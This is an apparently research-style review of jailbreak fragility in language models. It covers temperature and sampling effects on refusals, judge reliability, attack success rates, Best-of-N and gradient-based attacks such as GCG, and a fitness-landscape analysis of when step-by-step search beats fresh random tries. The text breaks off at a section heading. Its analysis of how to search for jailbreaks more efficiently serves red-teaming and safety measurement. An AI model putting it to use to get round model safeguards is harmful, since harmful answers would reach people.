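# Fragile jailbreaks and the limits of iterative optimisation

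## Safety-trained models, jailbreaks and two ways to search for them

A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained language model to give a harmful answer it would normally refuse. Researchers look for jailbreaks to test how well a model's safeguards hold, and others look for them to get the harmful answers. Many jailbreaks are fragile, meaning that the input works once, then fails when someone sends it again or changes it in a way a person would hardly notice. A searcher can try to improve a working input step by step, but if it worked mostly by luck, fresh random tries may do just as well for less effort.

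### Why refusal is a matter of probability

A large language model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It first learns to predict text from a very large collection. In safety training, which comes later, the developer has the model answer many requests and rewards some answers over others. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions*, released with the model GPT-5 in August 2025, describes two versions of safety training. OpenAI's earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply in full or refuse. GPT-5's training instead scores the answer. Breaking OpenAI's safety policies reduces the model's reward, more so for a worse breach, and a safe answer earns more reward the more helpful it is.

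Either way, training makes some answers unlikely but not impossible, so developers add other safeguards. An update to the International AI Safety Report (2025) lists data curation and monitoring systems among the year's advances, along with adversarial training, in which developers train a model on attacks. For now, this report considers only the model itself.

At each step the model gives every possible next token a score. Software turns the scores into probabilities and draws one token at random. Temperature (T) sets how random the draw is. The software divides each score z by T, which makes the probability of a token proportional to exp(z/T). Suppose there are only two possible opening words, one that starts a refusal and one that starts a compliant answer, and the refusal scores 2 points higher. The model opens with the refusal about 88% of the time at T = 1 and about 98% of the time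 at T = 0.5. As T approaches 0, that share approaches 100%. A full response takes hundreds of these draws, and one unusual draw near the start can change the rest of the answer.

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested how often models that typically refuse harmful requests still answer them. They gave five small open-weight models 313 such requests without jailbreaks. When Llama 3.1 8B always chose the top-scoring token, it answered 1.6% of the requests harmfully. When the researchers sampled 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo 3 7B, the most resistant of the five, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

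Far fewer than 10,000 draws are enough to show this instability. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four open models, five times each at several temperatures, and sorted the responses into refusal, partial answer and compliance. At temperature 1, the category changed between tries for 13% to 24% of requests, depending on the model. Responses to requests for copyrighted text varied far more than responses to any other kind, so some of this instability occurs where the line between harmful and harmless is vague.

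Setting the temperature to 0 usually doesn't remove all the randomness. Larsen still saw verdicts change for 5% to 12% of requests at that setting, partly because of grading errors. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the main cause on shared servers to batching. A server processes several users' inputs together, and the size of the group affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, which changes the rounding. The same input can therefore get a different answer when the server is busier. The number and version of the graphics chips also matter, according to *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, and small rounding differences in early tokens can cascade through a long chain of reasoning. Outsiders also can't always choose the temperature. OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* warns that the model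 ignores the setting.

### Success probability, judges and budgets

All this makes it natural to attach a number to each input. Write x for the exact input, y for one response drawn from the model, and J for the judge, the model or person that decides whether a response counts as harmful. The success probability is

p(x) = Pr[J(y) = 1],

the chance that a single response to x is harmful. Angell and colleagues call this quantity query-risk. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call it elicitation probability. Nobody observes p(x) directly. A searcher sends x many times and counts, and the count is only as good as the number of repeats.

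The estimate also depends on how accurately the judge grades responses. Angell and colleagues used a judge with a five-step scale from 0 to 1 and counted scores of 0.75 and above as harmful. A different cut-off would have given different probabilities. Larsen used two judge models to label the same responses, and they agreed on 89% of the labels. For Llama 3.1 8B, verdicts changed on 32% of requests under one judge and 27% under the other.

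Rare mistakes pile up under repetition. A judge that wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000 will, over 10,000 responses, hand out at least one false success on about 63% of requests. That is a reason for some caution about the 74% above. It is also why Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, read every flagged response by hand. (They were generous in another respect, and counted a response as a success if it gave relevant information, even incomplete.)

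The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of requests for which at least one try within the budget succeeds. It describes a whole search, while p(x) describes one input. If a tester makes 50 tries at each of 100 requests and gets 60 harmful responses spread over 40 of the requests, the ASR is 40%, but the per-try success rate is 60 out of 5,000, or 1.2%.

An ASR is hard to interpret without the budget used to reach it. *Fair ASR* (2026) argues for measuring that budget in calls to the target model. Every method that works without access to the target's internals must make these calls, whereas only some also use a second model to write inputs or a separate judge to guide the search. Access to the target is also what limits real attackers, and anyone can count the calls, even when the target is a closed commercial system. The drawback is that a search can make few calls to the target while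 relying heavily on the model that writes its inputs, so *Fair ASR* reports calls to that model separately.

### What the searcher can see

Searches differ greatly in the feedback they get. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, distinguish three levels of access. With white-box access, the searcher has the model and can compute gradients, the derivatives that describe how an output would change if the input changed slightly. At the next level, the searcher can't look inside the model but receives its scores or probabilities for each token; *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) calls this grey-box access. At the lowest level, the searcher receives only the finished text.

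A searcher who sees only the model's text can either use a judge that gives a graded score, so that a half-answer ranks above a flat refusal, or record only success or failure. The difference is large when successes are rare. If one input has p(x) = 0.001 and another has p(x) = 0.01, and each is tried ten times, all ten tries will fail with probability 99% for the first and 90% for the second. The success-or-failure record will therefore usually show ten failures for both, even though the second input is ten times as likely to succeed.

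Token probabilities can reveal such a gap without any waiting, if the searcher knows which tokens to check. Jones and colleagues point out that computing the probability of one particular harmful sentence takes a single pass through the model, but that this probability may be a poor guide to p(x) because the model can give useful harmful instructions in many other words.

Gradients provide the most detailed information, but the search is still hard. Text is made of discrete tokens, while a gradient describes the effect of tiny continuous changes that no edit to the wording can make. Nasr and colleagues consider current gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable for this reason, and also because small changes in wording can shift a model's behaviour in large and unpredictable ways. This fragility makes the search difficult even for someone with full access to the model.

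### Random tries and iterative optimisation

An imaginary machine has six dials and a lamp, and nobody has a diagram of it. At most settings the lamp almost never lights, at a few it lights now and then, and at a very few it may light nearly always.

One way to light the lamp is to set all six dials at random, press the button, and repeat until it comes on. Each attempt ignores the results of earlier ones. The other way is to start from a setting that has produced a flash, turn one dial slightly, and press again. The searcher keeps the change if the lamp seems to light more often, then continues from there. This helps if neighbouring settings behave alike and the searcher can tell a better setting from a lucky press. If every setting is unrelated to its neighbours, a small change works no better than a random spin and requires more record-keeping.

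Best-of-N is the first method applied to language models. The searcher tries up to N randomly altered versions of a request, each generated independently, and stops at the first success. The alterations, called augmentations, are surface changes that leave the request's meaning recognisable, such as odd capital letters in a text or background noise in a recording. The method needs no gradients or token probabilities. Hughes and colleagues introduced it under this name in December 2024, and it succeeded on about half of the requests or more with every text model they tried.

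Iterative optimisation covers any search in which new inputs build on the results of earlier ones. Nasr and colleagues describe a common loop behind most such attacks, whether driven by a gradient, a reinforcement-learning reward, a genetic algorithm that mutates and selects candidates, or a person working by trial and error. A search that uses only outputs or scores is gradient-free. The loop can include random draws, but unlike in Best-of-N, earlier results determine where the next draws fall.

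### Three things people call fragility

The word covers three separate findings, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

If a model refuses a jailbreak input that worked before, this shows only that p(x), the probability of a harmful response to that input, is below 1. The input's reliability is the measured share of harmful responses when the identical input is sent many times.

Brittleness, in the strict sense, is the drop in reliability when someone slightly alters a successful input. It concerns how p changes between neighbouring inputs.

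A jailbreak *fails to transfer* when the change that worked on one request does not work on another request or another model. A change or prefix that works across many requests has high *universality*.

None of these implies the others. On the machine with the dials, one setting might light the lamp on 15% of presses, as does every nearby setting, which makes it unreliable but not brittle. Another might light the lamp on every press but stop working if a dial moves slightly. Either setting could be useless on a second machine of the same make.

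They also affect search in different ways. Brittleness is the most basic problem, because a step-by-step method needs nearby candidates worth moving to. Low reliability mainly slows the method down, because the searcher has to test each candidate repeatedly to learn whether it is any good. Poor transfer means that work on one request may not help with the next.

Sensitivity to small changes can also help a searcher. Angell and colleagues had a model write 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 harmful requests, none of them meant as an attack, and estimated that rewording could change the probability of success by several orders of magnitude. Some rewordings raised the probability, and a searcher who can recognise those can build on them. The original requests were not successful jailbreaks, so this sensitivity is not brittleness as defined here.

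### The claim of December 2024

In an appendix on audio models, Hughes and colleagues made small edits, such as slightly faster playback, to recordings that had jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash. The edited recordings worked less reliably. From this fragility, they inferred that iterative techniques "may struggle to improve over BoN" (Best-of-N).

This inference is tentative because it rests on one set of experiments, which tested a handful of audio edits on a model that is now two years old. The edits were also fixed in advance, whereas an optimiser would try many and keep the best. Even if edits make a jailbreak less effective on average, a few could still improve it. Hughes and colleagues suggested more sophisticated black-box optimisation as future work to find more effective perturbations, and they thought token probabilities might give such a search a steadier signal than success rates.

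### One harmful answer, or an input that keeps working

Whether random tries "do as well" depends on what the searcher wants. Someone who wants a single set of instructions needs only one harmful response, so it doesn't matter if the input never works again. But sharing a jailbreak, or running it thousands of times, requires an input with a high p(x).

Jones and colleagues use a separate measure for each case. Their aggregate risk is the chance that at least one of n inputs, each sent once, produces the harmful behaviour: 1 − (1 − p(x₁))(1 − p(x₂))…(1 − p(xₙ)). Many small probabilities can combine to make this nearly certain. Their behaviour frequency is the share of inputs whose probability exceeds some threshold. If the threshold is 50%, a thousand inputs at 2% add nothing to it.

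Research is inconsistent about which of the two kinds of search it studies. *SelfGrader* (2026), a paper on detecting jailbreaks, defines the attacker's aim as finding the input with the highest probability of success, which suits someone who wants to reuse it. ASR counts a request as broken after one success, however unlikely that success was. Suppose a search starts from an input with p(x) = 0.02 and raises it to 0.6. That is a thirtyfold gain for someone who wants to reuse the input, but with a budget of 500 calls the ASR would barely change, because sending the original input 500 times already succeeds at least once more than 99.9% of the time.

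## What happens when a successful input is repeated or slightly changed

Best-of-N stops at the first harmful response, so it doesn't show whether the successful input would work again. Hughes and colleagues tested this by resending each successful input unchanged 100 times, or 200 times for audio. At temperature 1, these inputs produced harmful responses an average of 30% of the time for text, 25% for images and 15% for audio.

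The models all date from 2024, and they differed a lot:

| Model | Text, T = 1 | Text, T = 0 | Images, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 46.0% | 51.7% | 27.2% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 44.7% | 50.3% | 23.3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 15.5% | 23.4% | 19.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.9% | 15.0% | 29.3% |
| GPT-4o | 24.3% | 27.6% | 16.4% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.4% | 28.7% | 32.1% |
| Plain average | 28.6% | 32.8% | 24.6% |

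Some of the paper's summary figures don't match these rows. The introduction gives reliability as about 20%. The caption of the text table gives averages of 32% at temperature 1 and 47% at temperature 0, but the rows average 28.6% and 32.8%. The 30% in the main text may come from weighting every jailbreak equally instead of every model, which gives 30.2%. The two weightings differ because Best-of-N succeeded on more requests with some models than with others. Weighting by jailbreak gives only 34% at temperature 0, so the 47% looks like a mistake.

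Jailbreaks don't necessarily work more reliably on a model that is easier to jailbreak. With up to 10,000 tries per request, Best-of-N succeeded on 95% of requests with GPT-4o mini and 78% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But when the successful inputs were repeated, they worked 46% of the time on Sonnet, compared with 26% on GPT-4o mini.

Reliability varied widely between the audio recordings. In those repeats, which used Gemini 1.5 Flash, the mean was 15% but the median was about 2%, or four harmful responses in 200. If half of the recordings worked 2% of the time or less, the other half must have averaged at least 27%. Getting a second harmful answer would take about 50 more tries with a recording at 2%, and about four with one at 27%. A searcher who builds on the first recording that succeeds will therefore often start from a poor one. Retesting would reveal this, but it takes many repeats. Even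 after 200, an estimate of 2% has a standard error of one percentage point.

### Repeating at temperature 0

At temperature 0, most text jailbreaks worked either nearly every time or almost never. Roughly half of the jailbreaks found on Claude 3.5 Sonnet still worked, but only about one in seven of those found on Gemini 1.5 Pro did. The standard searches had run at temperature 1, so the jailbreaks that failed at temperature 0 had probably succeeded originally because of random sampling.

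Hughes and colleagues concluded that Best-of-N exploits randomness in the system and doesn't discover reliably harmful patterns. This fits Gemini 1.5 Pro better than the Claude models. When they ran entire searches at temperature 0, ASR on text dropped by 27.7% for Gemini 1.5 Pro but only 0.7% for Claude 3 Opus. With so little randomness left in the output, the successes on Opus must have come mainly from the augmentations. Sending each request 500 times at temperature 0 without augmentations barely raised ASR on any text model except Gemini 1.5 Pro.

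The all-or-nothing pattern could hold less consistently on newer commercial models. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026), at Qualcomm, sent 20 harmless prompts to two Claude models at temperature 0, ten times each. The exact-match rate between responses was 98.5% for Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% for Sonnet 4.6. Two refusals can use different words, so these rates don't measure how reliably a jailbreak works when repeated.

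### Newer tests of repetition

Nobody seems to have repeated the 2024 test on closed models from 2026, possibly in part because of the providers' terms of service. Monteuuis and colleagues tested jailbreaks only on open models because they thought systematic testing of commercial ones would probably break those terms.

The study by Monteuuis and colleagues comes closest to a replication. It covers Best-of-N and three methods in which another language model writes or refines the attack, on five models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters. When they counted an input as successful only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, the attack success rate was 12 to 24 percentage points lower than when they required only one.

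That fall is suspiciously small. An input with a reliability of 30% would produce ten harmful responses in a row about six times in a million, so if these inputs resembled those of 2024, ASR should have fallen almost to zero. The judge was probably grading the same response ten times. When the judge ran at temperature 0, asking for ten verdicts made no difference, and Monteuuis and colleagues attribute the whole fall to randomness in the judge. The result is a good reason to distrust a single verdict, but it provides little evidence about whether the inputs keep working.

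When the search accepted an input only after ten harmful verdicts in a row, the ASR in later retests was 12 to 30 points higher than when it accepted an input after one. Some of this gain comes from filtering out responses that are borderline for the judge, but a search can still select for consistency if it runs the extra checks.

*Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports that, with the other attack methods in its comparison, all 20 runs typically led to the same kind of response. This contrasts with the 2024 results and suggests that sampling randomness played almost no part. But 20 runs can't rule out low reliability, since an input that works 2% of the time would still fail all 20 times with probability 67%. An input that works 30% of the time, like the average jailbreak from 2024, would almost never give 20 matching results, so such inputs must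 have been uncommon in that comparison. The results may differ because random capital letters and a carefully built prompt aren't necessarily equally reliable.

*JailWAM* (2026) reports a retest, on models that control robots, of prompts that had succeeded with at least one random starting arrangement of a simulated scene. The share of prompts that stayed successful fell as the number of arrangements rose from one to 20, regardless of which language model had written them. If a prompt counted as successful only when it worked in every arrangement, this fall was almost inevitable. Each new arrangement also changes the model's input, so the test combines repeating a prompt with changing the input.

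Refusals can be unreliable too, as the repeated sampling by Angell and colleagues showed. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a model from 2023. They used a judge that assessed how specific and convincing each answer was. It flagged no successes when they sampled one response per request, but at least one success for half of the requests when they sampled 100. A cruder judge, which only checked that certain refusal phrases were absent, counted all 50 as successes. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection* (2026) also shows that success rises with the number of responses, and that much of the increase comes early. One harmful response is therefore weak evidence that an augmentation helped, because the plain request might have worked on the same try.

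### Small changes to a working recording

Hughes and colleagues doubted iterative optimisation because of how small edits affected recordings that had jailbroken Gemini 1.5 Flash. Resubmitting the identical file worked 14.57% of the time. Rendering the file again with the same augmentation cut this to 9.66%. The software that changes the speed is slightly random, so the new file sounded the same but differed slightly at more than half of the points in its waveform.

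Larger edits reduced reliability more. Adding a spoken "please" at the start of the request and "thanks" at the end reduced it to 2.45%. Speeding up the request by 10% before applying the augmentation reduced reliability by a factor of ten, to about 1.5%. The test also included lowering the pitch by one semitone and removing the smallest parts of an augmentation.

Editing the request presumably meant rendering the file again, which would account for part of the loss. Compared with the 9.66% baseline, the polite words cut reliability by a factor of four and the extra speed cut it by a factor of six to seven. These effects are still large for changes that don't alter the meaning of the request.

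Whether 1.5% is low depends on how often a fresh random augmentation succeeds, and another of the paper's experiments gives a rough estimate. Hughes and colleagues applied the same 480 random augmentations to all 159 requests. No augmentation succeeded on more than 4% of the requests, so the average success rate must have been below 4%. A later analysis of these data used 902 successes. If those were all the successes for one model and one set of voices, the average rate was 1.2% of the 76,320 combinations.

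On this estimate, a recording sped up by 10% was hardly better than a new random one, a recording with polite words was about twice as good, and the re-rendered file was about eight times as good. Part of that advantage comes from the requests, because the retest left out any that the search had never broken. This would mean that similar inputs do behave alike, but only if they are very close. A 10% change of speed may be too big a step. The experiment did not test a range of smaller speed changes, which could have shown where the benefit disappears.

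The published figures are also averages, which could hide the exceptions that an optimiser looks for. An average of 2.45% could mean that every edited file works 2.45% of the time, or that one in twenty works 49% of the time and the rest never work. In the second case, a searcher could find the files that work by retesting them. Telling the two cases apart would require results for each file and many different edits of it. The test also started from recordings that had already succeeded, and inputs selected for success should be expected to do worse on average after almost any change.

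Small changes to a recording do not always have a large effect. When Hughes and colleagues applied single augmentations to ordinary recordings of harmful requests, ASR rose by at most about 5 percentage points, even across wide ranges of speed, pitch, volume and background sound, and most requests were still refused. A small edit could, however, spoil one of the rare combinations of augmentations that succeeded.

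### The search for a pattern

If successful augmentations shared some feature, a searcher could aim for that feature without needing any single input to be reliable. The 4% ceiling already rules out a simple version of this, in which one of the 480 augmentations works on most requests. Two other families of attack have a milder form of the same problem. *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough* (2026) compares variants within each family, and in both, the best variant failed on requests that other variants could break.

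An augmentation might still suit a particular kind of request. For example, slower speech might help with questions about hacking. Hughes and colleagues sorted augmentations that had worked on Gemini 1.5 Flash into five clusters by their values and checked whether the requests in each cluster had similar topics. They saw no such pattern. They did think the successful augmentations bunched together, perhaps because models are weaker on audio unlike their training data. But the clustering method returns five groups whatever the data look like, so the evidence for bunching is only suggestive.

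They also trained classifiers to predict success from the six numbers that define an augmentation, together with a numerical encoding of the original recording. They scored the classifiers by AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Using all of these inputs gave an AUC of 0.65. Leaving out the encoding of the original recording gave the best result, 0.68, and leaving out the augmentation values gave the worst.

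Hughes and colleagues took this to mean that augmentations have limited predictive value. That is fair, but the classifiers had found a weak signal. The test set held about 540 recordings, so the standard error on the 0.65 is roughly 0.02.

The data also made the task hard. Each request had as many failures as successes, so knowing that a request was easy could not by itself help predict which recordings would work. This probably explains why the encoding of the original recording was useless. Each label also probably came from a single response, which would make the labels noisy. A recording that works 15% of the time would then usually be labelled a failure, and even a classifier that knew p(x) exactly would make mistakes. A predictor this weak might help a searcher skip some unpromising tries, but it would have to take little compute, and nobody has shown that it would work on new requests.

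Asking models how successful inputs differed from failed ones gave mixed results. When Hughes and colleagues showed text models lists of both, the models' descriptions revealed no differences. For audio, Gemini 1.5 Flash described the successful recordings as more robotic and monotone, and the failures as more varied and human. This seems to conflict with the paper's claim that models notice no difference, but it is weak evidence because it consists of one model's impressions as summarised by another, Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

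Hughes and colleagues ranked requests by how many tries Best-of-N needed. For most pairs of models, the rankings had correlations of 0.6 to 0.8. Repeated searches on GPT-4o mini with different random seeds produced rankings with correlations of 0.78 and 0.86. The number of tries was much less consistent, and often varied by several orders of magnitude for the same request. These results make it possible to predict fairly well which requests will be hard, but not which augmentation will work or after how many tries.

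### Brittle inputs found with gradients

Iterative optimisation produces some very brittle jailbreaks. In *SmoothLLM*, Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) studied suffixes, strings of characters that an attacker adds to the end of a request, on Vicuna and Llama 2, two open models released in 2023. The suffixes were generated with greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), a method that changes a suffix step by step and uses gradients to choose promising changes.

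Robey and colleagues randomly changed 5% to 20% of the characters in each suffix by inserting extra characters, swapping scattered characters for new ones, or overwriting a continuous patch. The attack success rate (ASR) fell by at least half at nearly every level of change. It fell below 1% when they changed 10% of the characters, but the paper is inconsistent about whether this happened with insertions and patches, according to the main text, or with swaps, according to the figure caption.

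To analyse a defence that randomly alters incoming prompts, they turned this fragility into a simplifying assumption. Let S be a suffix that works, S′ an altered version of the same length, and d(S, S′) the number of positions at which the two differ. S is *k-unstable* if

S′ fails ⇔ d(S, S′) ≥ k.

Every version of the input with fewer than k changes would work, and every version with k or more would fail, so the success rate would drop from 100% to zero at k changes.

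*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) tests the assumption that a jailbreak suffix stops working once enough of its characters are changed. It measures the attack success rate (ASR) on Llama 2 as the number of changed characters grows. ASR became extremely low but did not reach zero, which is strong evidence against the strict version of the assumption. The paper proposes a looser definition that allows a small probability, ε, that an altered suffix still works.

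GCG found these suffixes by making small changes, even though a few random changes to the finished suffix usually ruin it. This is possible because random edits show how a typical nearby suffix performs, while a search needs only one nearby suffix that performs better and a way to identify it. GCG can identify one before any harmful response appears, because it has access to the model's internals and can measure whether a compliant opening has become more likely. The suffixes are therefore a counterexample to the idea that brittleness alone defeats iterative optimisation. However, they don't show that optimisation would have worked on the recordings sent to Gemini, where the searchers saw only the responses.

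The effect of small changes is easier to study in images because a pixel, unlike a character, can change by a tiny amount. *FORCE* (Lin, Paren and colleagues, 2025) used gradients to find images that made the open model LLaVA-v1.5-7B begin its answer with a compliant phrase. The loss, which is the negative logarithm of that phrase's probability, was close to 0 for a finished image. A pixel change of 0.03 in the direction that most increased the loss raised it above 0.28, which was enough to make the attack fail, according to the paper. A change of 0.0002 to the model's weights could also stop the image from working.

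This test differs from the audio test because the pixels were changed in the worst direction for the attacker, whereas the edits to the recordings were chosen without regard to the model. The figures also show only how steeply the loss rises around a successful image, not how often a slightly altered image would get a harmful answer. Taken literally, a loss of 0.28 still gives the compliant phrase a probability of exp(−0.28), or about 76%.

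Lin and colleagues also found that longer optimisation made the images depend more on fine detail. Partway through the search, the attack relied mostly on broad shapes and shading, and removing fine detail did little harm. Late in the search, removing one narrow band of fine detail made the image fail. They then changed the search to favour images whose close neighbours also worked, and to rely less on fine detail. The resulting images transferred better to other models. On one set of requests, for example, ASR on Idefics3-8B rose from 53% to 64%. At least some of the brittleness therefore arose because the original search did not reward images for having neighbours that worked.

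## When local improvement can beat fresh random tries

A step-by-step search is worthwhile only if a working input has better neighbours and the searcher can recognise them with little effort. The audio retest by Hughes and colleagues roughly indicates how similar neighbouring recordings are.

### How much neighbouring inputs have in common

Suppose a searcher draws an input x at random, as Best-of-N does, and makes a small edit to get a neighbour y. Let m be the average success probability of fresh draws and r the correlation between p(x) and p(y). If edited inputs are as good on average as fresh draws and vary by as much, and if a straight line describes the relation, then the expected success probability of the neighbour is

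E[p(y) given p(x)] = m + r(p(x) − m).

The neighbour is as good as the original when r = 1 and no better than a fresh draw when r = 0. *Correlated and Uncorrelated Fitness Landscapes and How to Tell the Difference* (Weinberger, 1990) used the same equation for problems such as finding a protein that performs a task well, where neighbouring proteins differ in one building block.

The successful recordings worked 14.57% of the time when resent unchanged, and 9.66% of the time when rendered again. If m is 1.2%, the rough estimate from the 480 augmentations, then r for re-rendering is (9.66 − 1.2)/(14.57 − 1.2), or 0.63. The same sum for the other edits gives values close to zero:

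| Edit to a successful recording | Reliability afterwards | r if m = 1.2% | r if m = 1.7% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rendered again with the same augmentation | 9.66% | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| Polite words added | 2.45% | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Request sped up by 10% | about 1.5% | 0.02 | −0.02 |

The last column accounts for the requests that the retest left out. Using audio, Best-of-N broke 71% of the requests on Gemini 1.5 Flash. If all 902 successes fell on those requests, fresh draws worked on them about 1.7% of the time. The choice of m hardly matters for re-rendering, and r is about zero for the speed change either way.

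Most of the resemblance between a recording and its re-rendered copy seems to come from the sound itself. If easy requests explained the 0.63, the sped-up and polite versions should also have done much better than fresh draws, because they carried the same requests with the same augmentations. They did only a little better.

These values of r are slopes inferred from averages, because nobody measured p for a random sample of recordings and their neighbours. They also depend on the assumption that an edit doesn't change the overall average. Speeding up every request changes all the recordings in the same way, which could make them better or worse for reasons unrelated to r.

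### Regression toward the mean

Subtracting p(x) from both sides of the equation gives the expected change after an edit:

E[p(y) given p(x)] − p(x) = −(1 − r)(p(x) − m).

This is negative for every better-than-average input unless r is 1. Statisticians call the effect regression toward the mean. Very tall parents have children who are, on average, shorter than they are, but those children are still much more likely than other people's children to be taller than those parents. Similarly, an input selected for success will usually have worse neighbours even where step-by-step search works well. We would therefore expect the fall that Hughes and colleagues observed whether or not step-by-step search works well.

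Luck in the responses causes a separate fall in the success rate. A recording that Best-of-N has just found has succeeded in its only try, but repeating such recordings without any edits brings their average success rate down to 14.57%. This figure comes from new responses, so it is a fair baseline for the edits.

A better test is whether a neighbour beats the current input more often than a fresh draw does. *The Evolution of Evolvability in Genetic Programming* (Altenberg, 1994) similarly defines evolvability as a population's ability to produce variants fitter than any that yet exist. This ability depends on the best neighbours rather than the average one.

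Suppose that each input has an underlying score that follows a bell curve, with correlation r between neighbours, and that a higher score means a higher success probability. If the current input is a standard deviations above the mean, then

Pr[fresh draw is better] = 1 − Φ(a)

Pr[neighbour is better] = 1 − Φ(a√((1 − r)/(1 + r))),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. For any r above zero the square root is less than 1, so a neighbour is more likely than a fresh draw to be an improvement.

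About one fresh draw in 740 would beat an input three standard deviations above the mean. Among the input's neighbours, one in 610 would beat it if r = 0.02, one in 330 if r = 0.09, and one in 13 if r = 0.63. Even at r = 0.63, the average neighbour is a good deal worse than the input, at 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. A search could then do well by making small changes to the input, although a typical small change would make it worse.

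The bell curve, assumed for convenience, can't describe the success probabilities themselves. An input's chance of turning up as a random success is proportional to its success probability p, so the average reliability of these successes is m + σ²/m, where m and σ are the mean and standard deviation of p among fresh draws. Setting this equal to 14.57% gives a σ of about 4 percentage points, though the estimate is rough because Best-of-N keeps only one success per request. A bell curve with this standard deviation and a mean of 1.2% would put more than a third of all inputs below zero, so the real distribution must have many nearly useless inputs and a long tail of good ones. An underlying score could still follow a bell curve, but its r needn't match the ones in the table.

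Without that assumption, the published averages give only upper limits on the share of each group that works at least 14.57% of the time. The limit is 17% for the polite versions, since a larger share would push their average above 2.45%. It is 10% for the sped-up versions and 8% for fresh draws. The true shares could be anywhere from zero to those limits, and whether a search would succeed depends on where they fall.

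### Landscapes, smooth and rugged

Biologists and computer scientists have studied this problem for decades under the name of fitness landscapes. *Measuring the Evolvability Landscape to study Neutrality* (2007) defines a landscape as a set of candidates, a rule for which candidates count as neighbours, and a number for each candidate that measures how good it is. Re-rendering a recording and speeding it up lead to different neighbours, so the same recordings form a fairly smooth landscape under one edit and a very rugged one under the other.

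The usual measure of smoothness is the correlation length. A walker starts somewhere at random, moves to a random neighbour again and again without regard to quality, and records the quality at each step. If r is the correlation between one step and the next, the correlation length is

τ = −1/ln r.

If the correlation decays exponentially, it falls to about 37% after τ steps. Weinberger showed that the decay is approximately exponential on a wide class of landscapes. He tested this on an artificial family of landscapes in which a single parameter controls ruggedness, and measured correlation lengths of 25, 11 and 1.4 steps, where theory predicted 31, 11 and 1.4.

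His theory assumes that the landscape has the same statistics everywhere, so walks look statistically alike wherever they begin. His predictions about neighbours also assume that quality follows a bell curve. The first assumption may well fail for jailbreaks, since some requests are far easier than others.

For r = 0.63 the formula gives a correlation length of 2.2 steps, but re-rendering isn't really a walk. Each new file comes from the same augmentation settings, so the file is as close to the original after a thousand re-renderings as after one. A searcher would need similarly gentle edits whose changes can accumulate.

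At the rugged extreme, each candidate's quality is independent of its neighbours'. Kauffman and Levin (1987), in *Towards a General Theory of Adaptive Walks on Rugged Landscapes*, analysed how a climber who accepts only improvements fares there. A candidate with D neighbours has a 1/(D + 1) chance of being a local optimum, better than all its neighbours. Each improvement roughly halves the number of better neighbours. For a chain of 100 amino acids, which has 1,900 neighbours, the climb ends on average after at most about 11 improvements, or fewer than two if the climber always takes the best neighbour.

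On such a landscape the good inputs are isolated, so Best-of-N would do at least as well as climbing, and it would not run out of neighbours to try, as climbing can.

With fresh draws, each new best is harder to beat than the last. Kauffman and Levin showed that the expected wait for an improvement roughly doubles after each one, so a thousand draws bring only about ten improvements. Weinberger found that if quality follows a bell curve, the best of N draws is roughly √(2 ln N) standard deviations above the mean, which is 3.7 for a thousand draws and 5.3 for a million. Climbing is also slow on large landscapes of this kind, because a typical step brings a very small gain. Weinberger concluded that both methods are remarkably bad at finding the single best candidate, but someone looking for a jailbreak rarely needs the best one.

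Correlation between neighbours also doesn't guarantee that improvements lead anywhere useful. Fitness-distance correlation, which Jones and Forrest introduced in *Fitness Distance Correlation as a Measure of Problem Difficulty for Genetic Algorithms*, measures how each candidate's quality relates to its distance from the nearest best solution. If quality rises as the distance shrinks, following improvements should bring a search closer to a best solution. Calculating the correlation requires knowing the best solutions, but nobody knows the best input for a given harmful request. Researchers could substitute the best input found so far, but the result would depend on the search that found it.

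### How far to step

Kauffman and Levin compared the size of a search step to the distance moved in the Alps. The altitude one metre away is almost the same, while the altitude 50 kilometres away is unrelated. In one of their simulations, a search that made one change at a time improved quickly but stalled after about 60 steps. Searches that made two or three changes at a time kept improving, as did one that made four, though more slowly. Kauffman and Levin advised ignoring the correlation between neighbours early in a search and exploiting it later.

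The bell-curve model shows why. Suppose a searcher can test K neighbours without error, and let e be the expected best of K draws from a standard bell curve (about 2.5 when K is 100). Starting from a standard deviations above the mean, the best neighbour will on average be at

ra + e√(1 − r²).

This is largest when r = a/√(a² + e²). For an average input, with a = 0, the best r is 0, which means a fresh draw. The best correlation rises to 0.37 at a = 1 and 0.77 at a = 3. Lobo and Macready (1999), in *Landscapes*, reached the same conclusion about firms looking for better technology. A firm should search far from its current position when that position is poor or average, and close by once the search has found improvements.

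For the audio jailbreaks, this means that a searcher whose first success works about 2% of the time, which is typical, should draw another recording at random. A recording that works 27% of the time is a better starting point, but the edits would need to be gentle enough to keep r well above zero. In the model, the best of 100 neighbours of an input at a = 3 reaches 3.8 when r is 0.63, but only 2.8, below the starting point, when r is 0.09.

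Steps can also be too small. At r = 0.99, nearly half of the neighbours are improvements, but the best of 100 reaches only 3.3. The gains are also hard to detect when the searcher has to estimate each success probability from responses.

### The cost of telling two inputs apart

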